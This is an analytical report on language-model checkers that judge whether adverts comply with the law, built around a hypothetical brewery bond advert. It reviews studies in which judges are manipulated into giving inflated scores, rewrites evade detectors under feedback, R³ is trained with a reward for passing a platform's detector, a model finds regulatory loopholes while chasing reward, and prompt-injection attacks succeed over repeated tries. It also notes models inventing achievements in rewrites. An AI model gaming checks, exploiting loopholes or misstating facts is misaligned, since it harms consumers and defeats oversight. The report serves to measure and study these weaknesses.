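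These models are far smaller than the ones a bank would probably use. *FinGuard* (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on 1,020 requests to a financial chatbot, some of them disguised, under Chinese financial rules. Three experts labelled the requests and initially agreed on 87% of the labels. The researchers discarded 30 cases that the experts couldn't settle.

GPT-5.1 had an F1 score of 0.74 on the requests. That is poor, because 73% of the requests were violations, so flagging every request would have scored 0.84. The paper doesn't report what share of the violations GPT-5.1 approved, but the F1 score and the mix of cases imply that it was between 19% and 41%.

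A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, scored 0.17 before training and 0.90 after. The later score may overstate how well it would do elsewhere, since the same automated process produced both the training examples and the test requests. Dou and colleagues also had experts write 100 violating requests based on policy documents that the model had not seen. Its F1 scores imply that it caught 52 of them at first, and 88 after further training on those policies. This set had no compliant requests, so the test didn't measure whether the model had also begun to reject those more often.

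Both studies mostly concern people who ask a chatbot for something improper. A checker that reviews adverts has a different job. The brewery submits a finished page rather than asking how to mislead savers, and the checker has to judge how readers will interpret that page.

### Rewriting for a model's approval

A company can also have a language model rewrite a document to score better with another language model. Chuang, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging It, Washing It*, tried this with the climate disclosures that European companies send to CDP, an organisation that collects such reports and publishes an "A-List" of leading companies. GPT-4o-mini scored companies' answers about their emissions targets from 1 to 5. The researchers then had the same model rewrite answers from 100 companies outside the A-List to make the companies look greener.

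The model rewrote each answer three times. In the first version, it had to keep to the original facts and length. In the second, it had to keep to the facts but could change the length, and in the third it had no limits. The right-hand column below shows the gap between these companies' scores and those of the A-List companies, as a fraction of the scoring scale.

| Version | Average score | Gap to A-List companies |
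|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.96 | 0.17 |
| Rewritten, same facts and length | 3.20 | 0.11 |
| Rewritten, same facts | 3.52 | 0.03 |
| Rewritten, no limits | 3.59 | 0.02 |

Chuang and colleagues describe the scoring as quite robust, because rewriting with the same facts and length added only 0.24 points. But that gain closed about a third of the gap to the leading companies, and the gap almost disappeared when the model could also write at greater length. If an organisation approved every disclosure above a certain score, small gains like these could lift many companies above it.

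Part of the larger gain came from falsehoods. The model sometimes invented achievements even when the researchers told it not to, and a checker can't detect an invented figure from the text alone. No expert reviewed the rewritten answers, so we can't tell how much of each increase was undeserved. Some of the original answers were badly written, and clearer versions may have deserved their higher scores.

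The scores held up somewhat better when the model compared pairs of companies instead of rating each one separately. That is of limited use for legal compliance, because an advert must meet the law's standard whether or not other adverts are worse.

### Deliberate attacks on model judges

Computer scientists have studied the same problem more generally in research on "LLM-as-a-judge", meaning any use of a language model to grade or compare content. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, screened 863 works and reviewed 45 in detail. They conclude that these judges have significant vulnerabilities. Some of the 45 works use model judges to defend other systems or to measure results, so not all of them demonstrate vulnerabilities in the judges.

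The most relevant experiments are by Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*. Their attacker is much like a submitter, entitled to send in content and able to change it, but unable to alter the judge or its instructions. They tested 13 models and 15 methods of raising a poor answer's score.

On translation tasks, the most effective method raised the score in 95% of cases by more than any improvement in the content could justify. Any unjustified increase counted as a success, even one too small to change a verdict, so this figure sounds worse than it is. When the researchers also had judges choose between the manipulated answer and a good one, the judges failed to choose the good one 51% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

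The failure rate in these comparisons depended heavily on the kind of task. Across several methods and judges, it was between 62% and 74% for summaries and for computer code written from a description, but only 28% to 31% for logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest that judges of open-ended work have to weigh partly subjective qualities, which makes it harder to tell real quality from the appearance of it.

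If the same pattern holds in law, a checker would be easier to manipulate when it applies a standard than when it applies a rule. Checking for the FCA's risk warning is like answering a factual question, while deciding whether a headline misleads savers is closer to judging a summary. But this is an analogy, because none of the tasks involved legal compliance.

The results also varied with the model and the wording of its instructions, and no family of models resisted every method. Models built for stronger reasoning had no consistent advantage. Many of the judges were small open models from 2023 and 2024, so the study is limited evidence about the best current systems. The one commercial judge tested largely withstood the standard methods but gave inflated scores in response to a more elaborate one.

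### Submitters who get repeated feedback

In most of these tests, nobody revised the content in response to a particular checker's verdicts. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) allowed repeated feedback, and rewritten content that kept its meaning passed seven leading models about 80% of the time, up from 38% before rewriting.

The models applied Chinese online platforms' rules on matters such as spam, gambling and abuse, and no court or regulator had ruled on any of the content. The initial 38% is also unusually high, because every item had already passed a platform's moderation before users reported it. The increase is more informative than either figure, since each model received the same instructions before and after the rewriting.

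A language model judged whether the rewritten content had kept its meaning. People who checked a sample agreed in 228 of the 272 cases where it said yes, so some of the apparent evasions had become harmless. But people also found harm in most of the sampled content that the model had excluded, so the 80% may be too low. Jian and colleagues did not test compliant content, so it isn't clear how many lawful posts the same models would have rejected.

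### Companies that write for software

The experiments show only what a determined submitter could do. Some evidence that ordinary businesses behave this way comes from the reports that listed US companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Investors increasingly use software to read these filings. *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that automated downloads of the filings grew from 39% of all downloads in 2003 to 78% in 2016.

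Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, examined whether companies changed their writing in response. Their main test relies on Loughran and McDonald's 2011 publication of a list of words that count as negative in finance. Investors' software came to use the list widely. An older Harvard dictionary, meant for human readers, also marks words as negative, including many that are not on the 2011 list.

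After 2011, companies with many machine readers cut the negative words on the new list relative to negative words that appeared only in the Harvard dictionary. This is good evidence that they were writing for the software, because companies that had simply become more cheerful would have cut both kinds. Cao and colleagues ran a second test using the 2018 release of BERT, an early language model, and it supports the same explanation.

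The change was small. NBER reports that a company whose share of automated downloads was one standard deviation higher used fewer of the listed words, by about 0.1 percentage points, or roughly one word in every thousand. Such companies also formatted their filings to be easier for software to read, which helps investors without deceiving anyone. Managers at companies with more machine readers sounded more positive and excited on calls with investors, as measured by voice-analysis software.

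The companies wanted favourable readings from investors' software, not a checker's approval, and these results don't show that their filings became misleading. But the companies adapted without receiving a verdict on any individual document, because they could learn enough from a published list about how the software would read it. Cao and colleagues warn that this kind of feedback can lead to manipulation as well as to better communication. An organisation that publishes its checker's criteria should expect some submitters, including honest ones, to write to those criteria.

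Submitters can also adapt with much less work now than in 2011. For example, *R^3* (2026) describes an AI system that rewrites rejected adverts so that they pass a compliance check.

### False approvals under legal standards

These studies give good reason to expect more false approvals when submitters adapt, but they don't measure how many more there would be under a legal standard. The two closest to law, *EVADE-Bench* and *FinGuard*, used experts to label content under rules drawn from legislation or regulations, but neither let anyone revise the content in response to a model's verdicts. *EvoHarmBench* allowed such revisions, but it used platform rules.

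Combining the two kinds of result would be a mistake. For instance, a checker that wrongly approves 10% of unlawful adverts in a fixed test won't necessarily approve 20% when submitters get feedback. The brewery has less room for disguise than someone who advertises illegal gambling. Gamblers may be willing to decode an odd message, but ordinary savers won't buy a bond from a page they can't easily read. The brewery may not need disguise, though, because its headline is in plain English and can mislead people through what it leaves out.

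The effect should also depend on the legal requirement. If the approving firm uses ordinary software to compare the page's risk warning with the required text, the brewery can't get a missing warning approved by rewriting the rest of the page. A checker that decides whether the whole page is misleading has no required text to compare it with, so rewriting the page could change the decision.

Measuring the false approval rate is also harder under a standard, because a revision can change the correct answer. Suppose the brewery replaces "secure" with "secured on our buildings" and adds an explanation of the risks. If the checker now approves the advert, it may have made a mistake, or the advert may have become lawful. Counting every approved revision as a false approval would treat some correct decisions as errors, so qualified people would have to judge each approved version afresh. They would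 probably disagree more often than they did about the original, because a submitter who makes the smallest change needed for approval will tend to end up close to the legal line.

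## Can content pass the check and still break the law?

Suppose the checker rejects the brewery's advert and then approves a revised version. The brewery could have passed in any of five ways:

| What the brewery does | Example | Is the new advert lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the violation | It replaces the headline with an accurate description of the bond and its risks | Yes |
| Disguises the violation | It drops the word "secure", but the page still tells savers that their money is safe | No, because the page still misleads them |
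| Leaves out a material fact | The page correctly states that the brewery has pledged its buildings, but not that a bank has first claim on them | No, if the omission makes the rest misleading |
| Makes a false claim | The page cites a valuation of the buildings that never took place | No |
| Meets the letter of a rule and defeats its purpose | The brewery gives each buyer a van-load of its own beer, worth as much as a cash bonus, because the ban on incentives has an exception for a company's own goods | Unclear until a regulator or court decides |

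Everything below the first row is compliance gaming if the brewery does it to get past the checker. But gaming the checker isn't the same as breaking the law. The van-load of beer may turn out to be lawful, and a brewery can publish an unlawful advert without gaming the checker if it honestly believes a false valuation.

### The impression that readers get

Disguised claims and missing facts are both unlawful because the law judges an advert by its likely effect on readers. The FCA's duty to be fair, clear and not misleading works this way, and the FTC (1983) explains the US version in more detail in its policy statement on deception. An advert is deceptive if it contains a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead people acting reasonably in the circumstances. The statement, omission or practice must also be material, meaning likely to affect what they choose. The FTC doesn't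 have to show that the advert deceived anyone.

The FTC judges an advert by its "net impression", a phrase from an earlier case about selling encyclopaedias, and looks at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". A checker that goes through an advert sentence by sentence and finds each one true therefore hasn't applied the test. Accurate text further down may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. Small print and standard disclaimers may not correct it either.

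The FTC also holds a seller liable if reasonable people could read an advert in more than one way and one of those meanings is false. If reasonable savers read "secure" as "safe", the brewery couldn't defend the word by pointing to its legal meaning. A revised advert can have the same problem if its new wording is technically correct but still carries the old false meaning.

Whether an advert breaks the law can also depend on its audience. When an advertiser targets a particular group, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would react. A page that is clear to professional investors might mislead people who have never bought a bond. On a platform, the advertiser often chooses the audience in a separate menu, so a checker that receives only the advert may have no information about who will see it.

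The test has limits that protect honest advertisers. A seller of "Danish pastry" isn't liable just because a few people think it comes from Denmark. Exaggeration that nobody takes seriously is generally acceptable. An omission is deceptive only if the missing information was needed to keep a claim or a reasonable expectation from being misleading.

A better model could find a disguised claim, because the evidence is on the page. Most of the evasion rates in the previous section are for disguised claims. To catch an omission, the checker has to know what is missing, which is easy if a rule lists the fact, as the FCA's rules do for the risk warning. But there may be no rule in the checker's instructions about the bank's first claim on the buildings, and nothing on the page reveals it. A careful compliance officer would think to ask who else has a claim on the buildings, but a checker that can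 only approve or reject the page can't ask.

### Evidence that the advertiser must already hold

A claim can break the law even if it is true. In a second policy statement, the FTC (1984) confirmed that advertisers need a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim before they publish it. The FTC reasoned that a factual claim implies that the advertiser has grounds for it, and that people would rely on the claim less if they knew there were none. A firm that lacks this basis on the day of publication has broken the law, even if it finds evidence later. The FTC may consider the later evidence when it decides whether to bring a case or how broad an order should be.

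How much evidence a firm needs depends partly on the advert. If the advert refers to tests, the firm must have those tests. Otherwise the FTC weighs, among other things, the kind of claim, the harm if it is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of gathering evidence for it, and how much evidence experts in the field would think reasonable. A claim that savers' money is safe would need strong support, because people who believed it could lose a great deal if it were false.

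The duty also covers implied claims. Suppose the brewery states that its buildings are worth twice what it is borrowing, and the checker rejects the statement because the brewery has supplied no valuation. The brewery then replaces the figure with the vaguer claim that the buildings cover the debt. A checker that looks for unsupported numbers would now find none, but under the FTC's approach the brewery still needs a valuation.

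### Why a false fact can be invisible

Imagine two breweries that publish the same page, word for word. One has a proper valuation of its buildings and the other made the figure up. A checker that sees only the page has to treat them alike. If it approves such pages with probability a, it wrongly approves the dishonest brewery with probability a and wrongly rejects the honest one with probability 1 − a. For these pages:

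false approval rate + false rejection rate = a + (1 − a) = 1

The check does no better than a coin toss at telling the two cases apart, and a more capable model can't improve on this because its input is the same in both. Stricter instructions only make the errors hurt honest breweries instead of savers.

Real pages are rarely identical, so a real checker can do somewhat better. It can detect conflicting figures on a page, a claim that contradicts something widely known, or an absurd promise, such as the 10% weekly return in the adverts that Reuters tested on Meta. But these clues mostly catch careless liars, because an adaptive submitter can learn from rejections which claims look implausible and settle on a false one that looks plausible.

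The submitter may not know that a claim is false. A language model that drafts the text may invent achievements, as the one tested by Chuang and colleagues did, and a company that submitted such a draft without reading it closely would be making a false statement by accident. Good scores on existing tests are weak evidence that a checker would catch false claims. Marino and colleagues, for example, deliberately left false descriptions out of their collection of technical documents. Requiring supporting documents helps only if somebody other than the submitter can confirm them, since documents such as valuations can also be forged.

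Scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram show the problem on a large scale. On December 3, 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act by doing too little about them. Its investigation found "millions of these deceptive advertisements", according to CNA's *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads* (2026). Smalley (2026), in *European Commission*, describes one tactic in which AI-generated versions of public figures say they have made money from an investment that doesn't exist, and the advert leads to a fake website that asks for payment details.

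An advert like this can look like an ordinary testimonial. It is unlawful because the person never gave the testimonial and the investment isn't real. To establish either fact, a checker would have to recognise the forgery, follow the link or consult a source outside the advert.

The finding isn't a final ruling, and Meta "firmly" rejected it, according to an Associated Press report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). It mainly concerns how Meta assessed and reduced the risk, so it doesn't include an error rate for Meta's models. It also doesn't show whether the advertisers revised rejected adverts or passed on the first attempt.

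### Software that rewrites rejected adverts

Submitters no longer have to write the second version themselves. In July 2026, researchers at Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, published a system that does it for video adverts (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *R³*). They say that advertisers on online platforms have millions of adverts rejected every day, far too many to correct by hand. The system extracts the speech and on-screen text from a rejected video, and a language model replaces the offending sentences. Other software then re-records the speech in a copy of the original voice and adds the new captions.

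The language model first learned from examples of corrected adverts. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several attempts, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. Slightly simplified, the score (or reward) was:

reward = w₁ × format + w₂ × pass + pass × (w₃ × few edits + w₄ × coherence)

"Format" rewards an answer that the editing software can use. "Pass" is 1 if the platform's own violation detector, the checker here, approves the new text, and 0 otherwise. "Few edits" is 1 while the number of changed sentences stays within a limit, and falls beyond it. A limit of seven worked best. "Coherence" is the share of changes that another language model rates as fluent and faithful to the original message.

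In the last stage of training, the four weights were 0.1, 5, 0.4 and 0.5. The last two terms counted only if the rewrite passed the check, so the model earned nothing extra for a graceful rewrite that the detector rejected. A well-formed rewrite scored 0.1 if it failed and between 5.1 and 6 if it passed.

The test set contained about 1,000 adverts.

| System | Compliant | Coherent | Both | Sentences changed |
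|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 50.3% | 45.1% | 22.7% | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on examples only | 82.6% | 87.5% | 72.2% | 7.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.1% | 98.0% | 74.4% | 6.2 |
| R³ | 85.5% | 94.7% | 81.0% | 7.5 |

In a three-day trial on a live advertising platform, 86.5% of R³'s rewrites were compliant, compared with 83.9% of those from the version trained only on examples. Advertisers also adopted R³'s rewrites 21% more often, but Chen and colleagues keep the actual adoption rates confidential.

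Chen and colleagues don't identify who or what judged whether the rewrites in their test were "compliant". In training, the platform's detector made that judgment. If the same detector scored the test, then 85.5% is the share of rewrites that passed the check, not the share that obeyed the law. They mention no lawyer at either stage. Gemini 3 Flash judged coherence, so Gemini's own coherence score of 98% may be inflated.

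R³ arguably does mostly honest repair. Two of the four kinds of violation it handles are superlatives, such as calling a product the best, and absolute claims, such as calling it essential for everyone. China's Advertising Law bans the word "best" outright, so an app that stops using it no longer breaks that rule. R³ did best on these two kinds, with 98.9% and 96.6% of its rewrites counted as compliant. R³ also instructs the model to remove the violation completely and leave the rest alone. For an advertiser who made an innocent mistake, this is a quick and cheap correction.

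One objection to R³ is that its reward gives the same five points to a rewrite that removes a violation and to one that only gets it past the detector. The other reward terms favour keeping the original message and changing little. That is harmless if only the wording was unlawful. If the message itself was unlawful, a rewrite that fixes the violation has to change the message and may lose points for coherence, while one that hides the violation from the detector can keep those points.

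This is a bigger concern for the other two kinds of violation, misleading exaggeration and claims that cite figures. Whether an advert exaggerates what a skin cream does depends on the cream, so it can't be judged from the text alone. R³ had its lowest compliance rate on exaggeration, at 76.2%. Removing a statistic may get an advert past the detector, but a duty like the FTC's requires evidence for any claim the advert still implies.

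The published results don't show which of the two cases is true. If the detector approves every advert that R³ truly repairs, a compliance rate of 85.5% could mean that R³ repaired 800 of 1,000 adverts and the detector wrongly approved 55 of the rest, or that R³ repaired only 500 and the detector wrongly approved 355 of the rest. Only an independent review of the approved rewrites could show which happened. Until then, it seems reasonable to trust the reward for bans on particular words and to distrust it for claims about what a product does.

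Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they optimised the system against one moderation system and a fixed set of guidelines, and that it may need retraining when these change. They present this as a practical limitation, but it is also what one would expect if the model had learned what the detector flags, which may or may not match what the law prohibits.

### Obeying the words and defeating the purpose

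The van-load of beer involves no disguise, omission or false claim. Doreen McBarnet, a sociologist of law, calls this kind of behaviour "creative compliance". *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) describes people who obey the letter of the law "while totally undermining the policy behind the words". It draws partly on her research with Christopher Whelan into company accounts.

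One of McBarnet's examples is the "orphan subsidiary", which well-known British companies used in the 1980s. The law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' debts in its accounts, so that investors could see what the whole group owed. It defined a subsidiary as a company in which the parent owned more than half of the equity or controlled who sat on the board. Some parents therefore set up companies in which they owned exactly half of the equity and appointed exactly half of the directors, but gave their own directors twice as many votes. The parent then controlled the company's decisions while keeping the company's debts out of its own accounts. A checker with the legal definition and all the facts would have correctly found that the company was not a subsidiary.

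According to McBarnet, nobody can say whether such an arrangement is lawful until a court decides. It often succeeds because nobody contests it.

Lawmakers tried to fix this with broader rules. A new definition of a subsidiary depended on whether the parent actually exercised control. Companies then formed joint ventures split evenly between two partners, and each partner maintained that neither was in control. British accounting regulators also adopted a general principle that companies must report the substance of their transactions and not just their legal form. The principle took nine years to write, partly because critics found it too vague, and by 2001 the regulators had enforced it only once, against a small company. Demands for guidance also tend to turn a principle back into rules. *Good Faith and Law Evasion*, a law review article, argues that narrow rules can leave the law a step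 behind and that broad standards inevitably cover too much.

McBarnet described this problem long before anyone used language models to check compliance. When British judges struck down a tax scheme, they remarked that it had no business purpose and was finished by lunchtime. Advisers studied the judgment, and later schemes had a business purpose and a longer timetable. A checker that explains its rejections gives submitters the same kind of information in seconds.

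Second, McBarnet suggests that companies may be more cautious when they can't predict how a regulator will apply a principle. A checker that gives a verdict on any number of drafts removes much of that uncertainty. British tax officials faced a slower version of this problem when advisers asked for informal opinions on the plans of unnamed clients. The officials preferred not to give these opinions, but they valued the requests as a way to learn about the latest schemes.

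### Do language models find loopholes by themselves?

Creative compliance used to require expensive advisers. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (June 2026) tested whether a language model would find loopholes merely because it earned points for good results. Their test, SocioHack, consists of 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two reconstruct real rules, on subjects from insider trading to airline tickets, as they stood before a known loophole was closed. Another 20 are invented but realistic and contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 retell those in fantasy settings.

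The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, read the rules and the list of outcomes that earned or lost points, and wrote a plan to score well. Nobody told it to look for loopholes. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, worked out which actions the plan involved, what would happen and how many points it earned. After each round, the researchers' software wrote a new rule to close every loophole that had worked, and a plan that broke one of these new rules earned nothing. Qwen trained on its scores for ten rounds, producing 60 plans for each rule system.

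The plans matched 61.25% of the changes that real institutions had later made to close loopholes. Liu and colleagues compared this rate with three ways of using the same model without training it, each with the same number of plans.

| Method | Loopholes found, real rules | Planted loopholes found, realistic | Planted loopholes found, fantasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on its scores | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |
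| Untrained, 60 separate attempts | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Untrained, shown each new rule | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| Untrained, combining its best plans | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the effect of training, but on the real rules it added only 7.5 percentage points to what 60 separate attempts achieved. On the planted loopholes, the trained model did no better than the best alternative. The untrained results may matter more to anyone who runs a checker, because they suggest that a submitter with an ordinary model and some patience could find many of the gaps in a set of rules.

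The model may have remembered some of the loopholes instead of discovering them, since all the historical ones are public. In the simulation of US drug patents, for example, the loopholes came up in the same order as real reforms from 2003 and 2013, which could be due to reasoning or recall. But in the fantasy settings, which serve as a control, every method found at least half of the planted loopholes, so memory can't be the whole explanation.

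The model may also have learned the simulator's quirks instead of the gaps in the rules. Human reviewers accepted the simulator's interpretation of the plans about 90% of the time. When the software judged whether plans matched real rule changes, it agreed with human verdicts on 93 of 100 pairs. The model also couldn't reliably tell which of two plans the simulator would score higher. That result is only weak reassurance, because training can make a model exploit a quirk it can't describe.

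Even if the simulation works as intended, it supports only limited claims about real law. Liu and colleagues treat the results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measurement of damage. They chose the historical rules because each had a known loophole, so the results don't show how common loopholes are. Some of the rules are private, such as an airline's terms or the salary cap in American basketball, and getting around those doesn't necessarily break any law. Most importantly, a match means only that a plan aimed at the same weakness as a later reform, not that the plan would have worked. A real court can look at the purpose of a rule and reject a scheme that obeys its words, and no court or regulator considered any of these plans.

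Liu and colleagues also continued training for 100 rounds in five of the historical systems, which is a closer parallel to the brewery and its checker. Later plans often kept an old loophole but were worded more like the rules meant to close it. They attribute this to new rules that targeted a plan's wording rather than how it worked. However, most of these plans scored poorly, and in the final round no plan passed in four of the five systems, so the added rules did eventually have an effect.

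When Liu and colleagues asked the model to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37% of them as exploitative. It did well on plans that openly raised a legal or ethical problem, but badly on those that relied on an ambiguous procedure or on how several rules interacted. A firm that uses one model to both draft and check its adverts could therefore miss many of the loopholes that its drafts exploit.

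## How many violations get through in use, and how can that be measured?

The number of unlawful adverts that reach the public depends on the checker's error rates, the share of submitted adverts that are unlawful, and how often submitters try again after a rejection. Suppose a platform's checker reviews 10,000 adverts, of which 5% are unlawful. It approves 10% of the unlawful adverts and rejects 5% of the lawful ones.

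| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Compliant | 9,025 | 475 | 9,500 |
| Total | 9,075 | 925 | 10,000 |

More than half of the rejections (475 of 925) are mistaken, even though the checker correctly approves 95% of the compliant adverts. There are 19 compliant adverts for every violating one, so even a low error rate on compliant adverts produces many mistaken rejections. Only 0.6% of the approved adverts break the rules, but this is mostly because few violating adverts were submitted, and 95% of adverts would be compliant even if the platform approved everything.

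If the violators adapt and the false approval rate rises to 60%, the checker approves 300 violating adverts instead of 50. The public sees six times as many unlawful adverts, but they still make up only about 3.2% of all approvals. If only half of the violators adapt, 175 violating adverts get through.

When violations are rarer, even a tiny false rejection rate matters. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the social media platform Pinterest measures violations. In its example, if 0.1% of content breaks a policy and a model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the model's flags are false.

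### What a platform can learn from its own rejections

A platform normally sees only the bottom row of the table, which shows that its checker rejected 9.25% of the adverts. This is nearly twice the true base rate. If the platform knows the checker's error rates, it can correct the figure:

base rate = (share rejected − false rejection rate) / (1 − false approval rate − false rejection rate)

Here that gives (0.0925 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.05) = 0.05, which is the right answer. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the same correction, which statisticians have used for medical tests since 1978. They estimate the error rates from cases that people have also labelled, and widen the margin of error because there are few such cases. In one of their examples, it takes about 200 labelled cases to get a confidence interval narrower than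 10 percentage points, which would still be far too wide for a platform with a base rate of 5%.

The correction also assumes that the checker's error rates in use are the same as on the labelled set, which may not hold once submitters adapt. In the example, rejections fall from 925 to 675 when the violators adapt. With the old error rates, the formula gives a base rate of 2.1%. The platform would conclude that violations had fallen by more than half and that about 21 were getting through, when 300 actually were. A drop in rejections doesn't by itself show whether submitters are complying more or evading the checker more often.

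### Moving the threshold

Many checkers can give each advert a score for how likely it is to break the rules, and the operator sets the threshold for rejection. A lower threshold catches more violations but rejects more compliant adverts. The table below shows this trade-off for the same 10,000 adverts, assuming that the scores of violating and compliant adverts follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

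| Threshold | False approval rate | False rejection rate | Violations approved | Lawful adverts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 2% | 19% | 10 | about 1,820 |
| Strict | 5% | 10% | 25 | 950 |
| Original | 10% | 5% | 50 | 475 |
| Lenient | 27% | 1% | about 137 | 95 |

Each stricter threshold rejects more lawful adverts for every extra violation it stops. Moving from the lenient threshold to the original one rejects about four more lawful adverts per violation stopped, moving from the original to the strict one rejects 19, and the last step rejects about 58. The strict threshold is therefore better than the original only if a false approval does at least 19 times as much harm as a false rejection. That may well be true of an investment scam, but probably not of a missing full stop in a disclaimer. Meta's rule of banning only advertisers it rated at least 95% likely to be frauds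 was extremely lenient by this measure.

Changing the instructions can involve a similar trade-off. *The Follow-Up Effect* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that decide routine requests, such as refunds and insurance claims, by comparing written criteria with verified records. Telling the models to treat everything the customer writes as unverified sharply reduced wrong approvals for three of the four model families. But one of these three, Claude Haiku 5.5, also approved fewer requests that the verified records supported.

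An operator can't choose a threshold once and assume the table will stay accurate. If submitters learn to write violating adverts that score like compliant ones, the two curves move closer together and every threshold gives worse results.

### Published figures that are easy to misread

Studies use different totals to calculate rates for the same errors. Chai, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Towards Automated Quality Assurance of Patent Specifications*, tested a checker that looks for problems such as promotional language, missing sections and spelling mistakes in patent documents. The checker examined 10,841 sentences from 160 documents, half of them written by AI tools. It caught all 543 violating sentences, and its precision was 91.17%.

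Precision is the share of flagged sentences that were violations, so the checker must have flagged about 596 sentences, of which about 53 were compliant. Those 53 were about 0.5% of the 10,298 compliant sentences, which is the false rejection rate. Chai and colleagues report that figure too, but they also call the 8.83% of flags that were wrong a "false positive rate", a term that usually means the share of compliant items flagged. A reader who took it that way would expect about 900 wrong flags instead of 53.

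Precision also depends on how common violations are. If they had been ten times rarer and the error rates the same, about half of the flags would have been wrong. False flags also add up over a document. The documents averaged 68 sentences, so if errors were independent, a patent office that rejected any document with a flagged sentence would wrongly reject nearly 30% of fully compliant documents of that length.

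The perfect detection rate deserves some caution. Chai and colleagues give its margin of error as zero, but they calculated it by resampling the same sentences, and because the checker had missed no violations in them, the margin could only be zero. They compare the checker with "expert annotations" without saying how many experts there were, what qualifications they had or whether they had seen the checker's verdicts. All three authors work at Patsnap, which their paper lists among the commercial platforms that draft patents.

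*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a different problem, because most of its cases were violations. In the study, AI agents handled 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. A checker then judged whether each agent had followed the required procedure, for instance by giving the customer a legally required notice. The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts with a human expert's on 120 recorded conversations.

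| | Model passed | Model failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert failed | 10 | 83 | 93 |
| Expert passed | 23 | 4 | 27 |

The model agreed with the expert 88% of the time, but a program that marked every conversation as a violation would have agreed 78% of the time. The model approved 10 of the 93 conversations with violations, a false approval rate of 11%, and rejected 4 of the 27 compliant ones, a false rejection rate of 15%. With so few cases, the actual false approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 19%. Ten of the model's 33 approvals were wrong, which is 30%. If it had the same error rates on traffic where 5% of conversations contained violations, only about 0.7% of its approvals would be wrong. The share of approvals that are wrong depends on this base rate as well as on the checker.

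The expert was a software engineer, not a lawyer. Yu and colleagues also used these same conversations to refine the checker, and they warn that this was not an independent test. They use "false-pass" to describe a run in which an agent achieved the customer's goal but broke the procedure, which happened in 55.5% of the 840 runs in the main experiment. That rate therefore measures the agents' conduct, not the checker's mistakes.

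Agreement between two models doesn't establish how many violations get through either. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on 720 conversations, the share that passed both the outcome and the procedure checks changed only from 13.9% to 14.7%. But the procedure verdicts differed in about 56 conversations, and the comparison doesn't show which model was right in those cases.

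Medical researchers face the same difficulty, and their reporting standard for diagnostic tests asks for a table of test results against true diagnoses, according to *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a review of software that detects breathing problems from lung sounds. With the table's four numbers, a reader can calculate either error rate and work out what it would mean at another base rate. The review found that many studies did not give enough figures to reconstruct the table. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a newer version of the standard that sets minimum reporting criteria for tests that use AI.

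### Repeated tries

Suppose a checker has a 5% chance of approving an unlawful advert each time somebody submits it. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one approval in n tries is:

chance of approval = 1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

For twelve tries, that comes to 46%. Chettupalli and Dingari (2026), in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, found a similar effect in simulations of a registry for "skills", which are files of instructions that help AI agents with particular tasks. The registry tests whether each skill improves an agent's results. A useless skill had about a 2.7% chance of passing a single test, but when its author submitted it 20 times, it passed at least once 42.4% of the time. This fell to 2.4% when a single allowance for error was spread across all 20 tries, which made each test harder to pass by luck. They also show that if the chance of a wrong pass never falls below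 some fixed level, an author who keeps resubmitting will almost certainly succeed eventually.

Their tries were close to independent because the registry used fresh test questions each time. A compliance checker rereads much the same advert, so its verdict on one try is a good guide to its verdict on the next. A 5% false approval rate could mean that every unlawful advert has a 5% chance of passing on each try, or that 5% of them always pass and the rest never do. A test with one try per advert can't distinguish these cases, but after twelve tries the share approved at least once would be 46% in the first case and still 5% in the second.

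Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures in July 2026 that show how large this difference can be. They are for a different task, in which attackers try to take control of an AI agent through material it reads. A single attack on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and attackers who could make 15 attempts succeeded at least once 20.0% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, that second figure would have been about 38%. In another test, attackers made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios against Claude Opus 5. About 0.5% of the attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. If the successes had been independent, they would have been spread over about nine scenarios.

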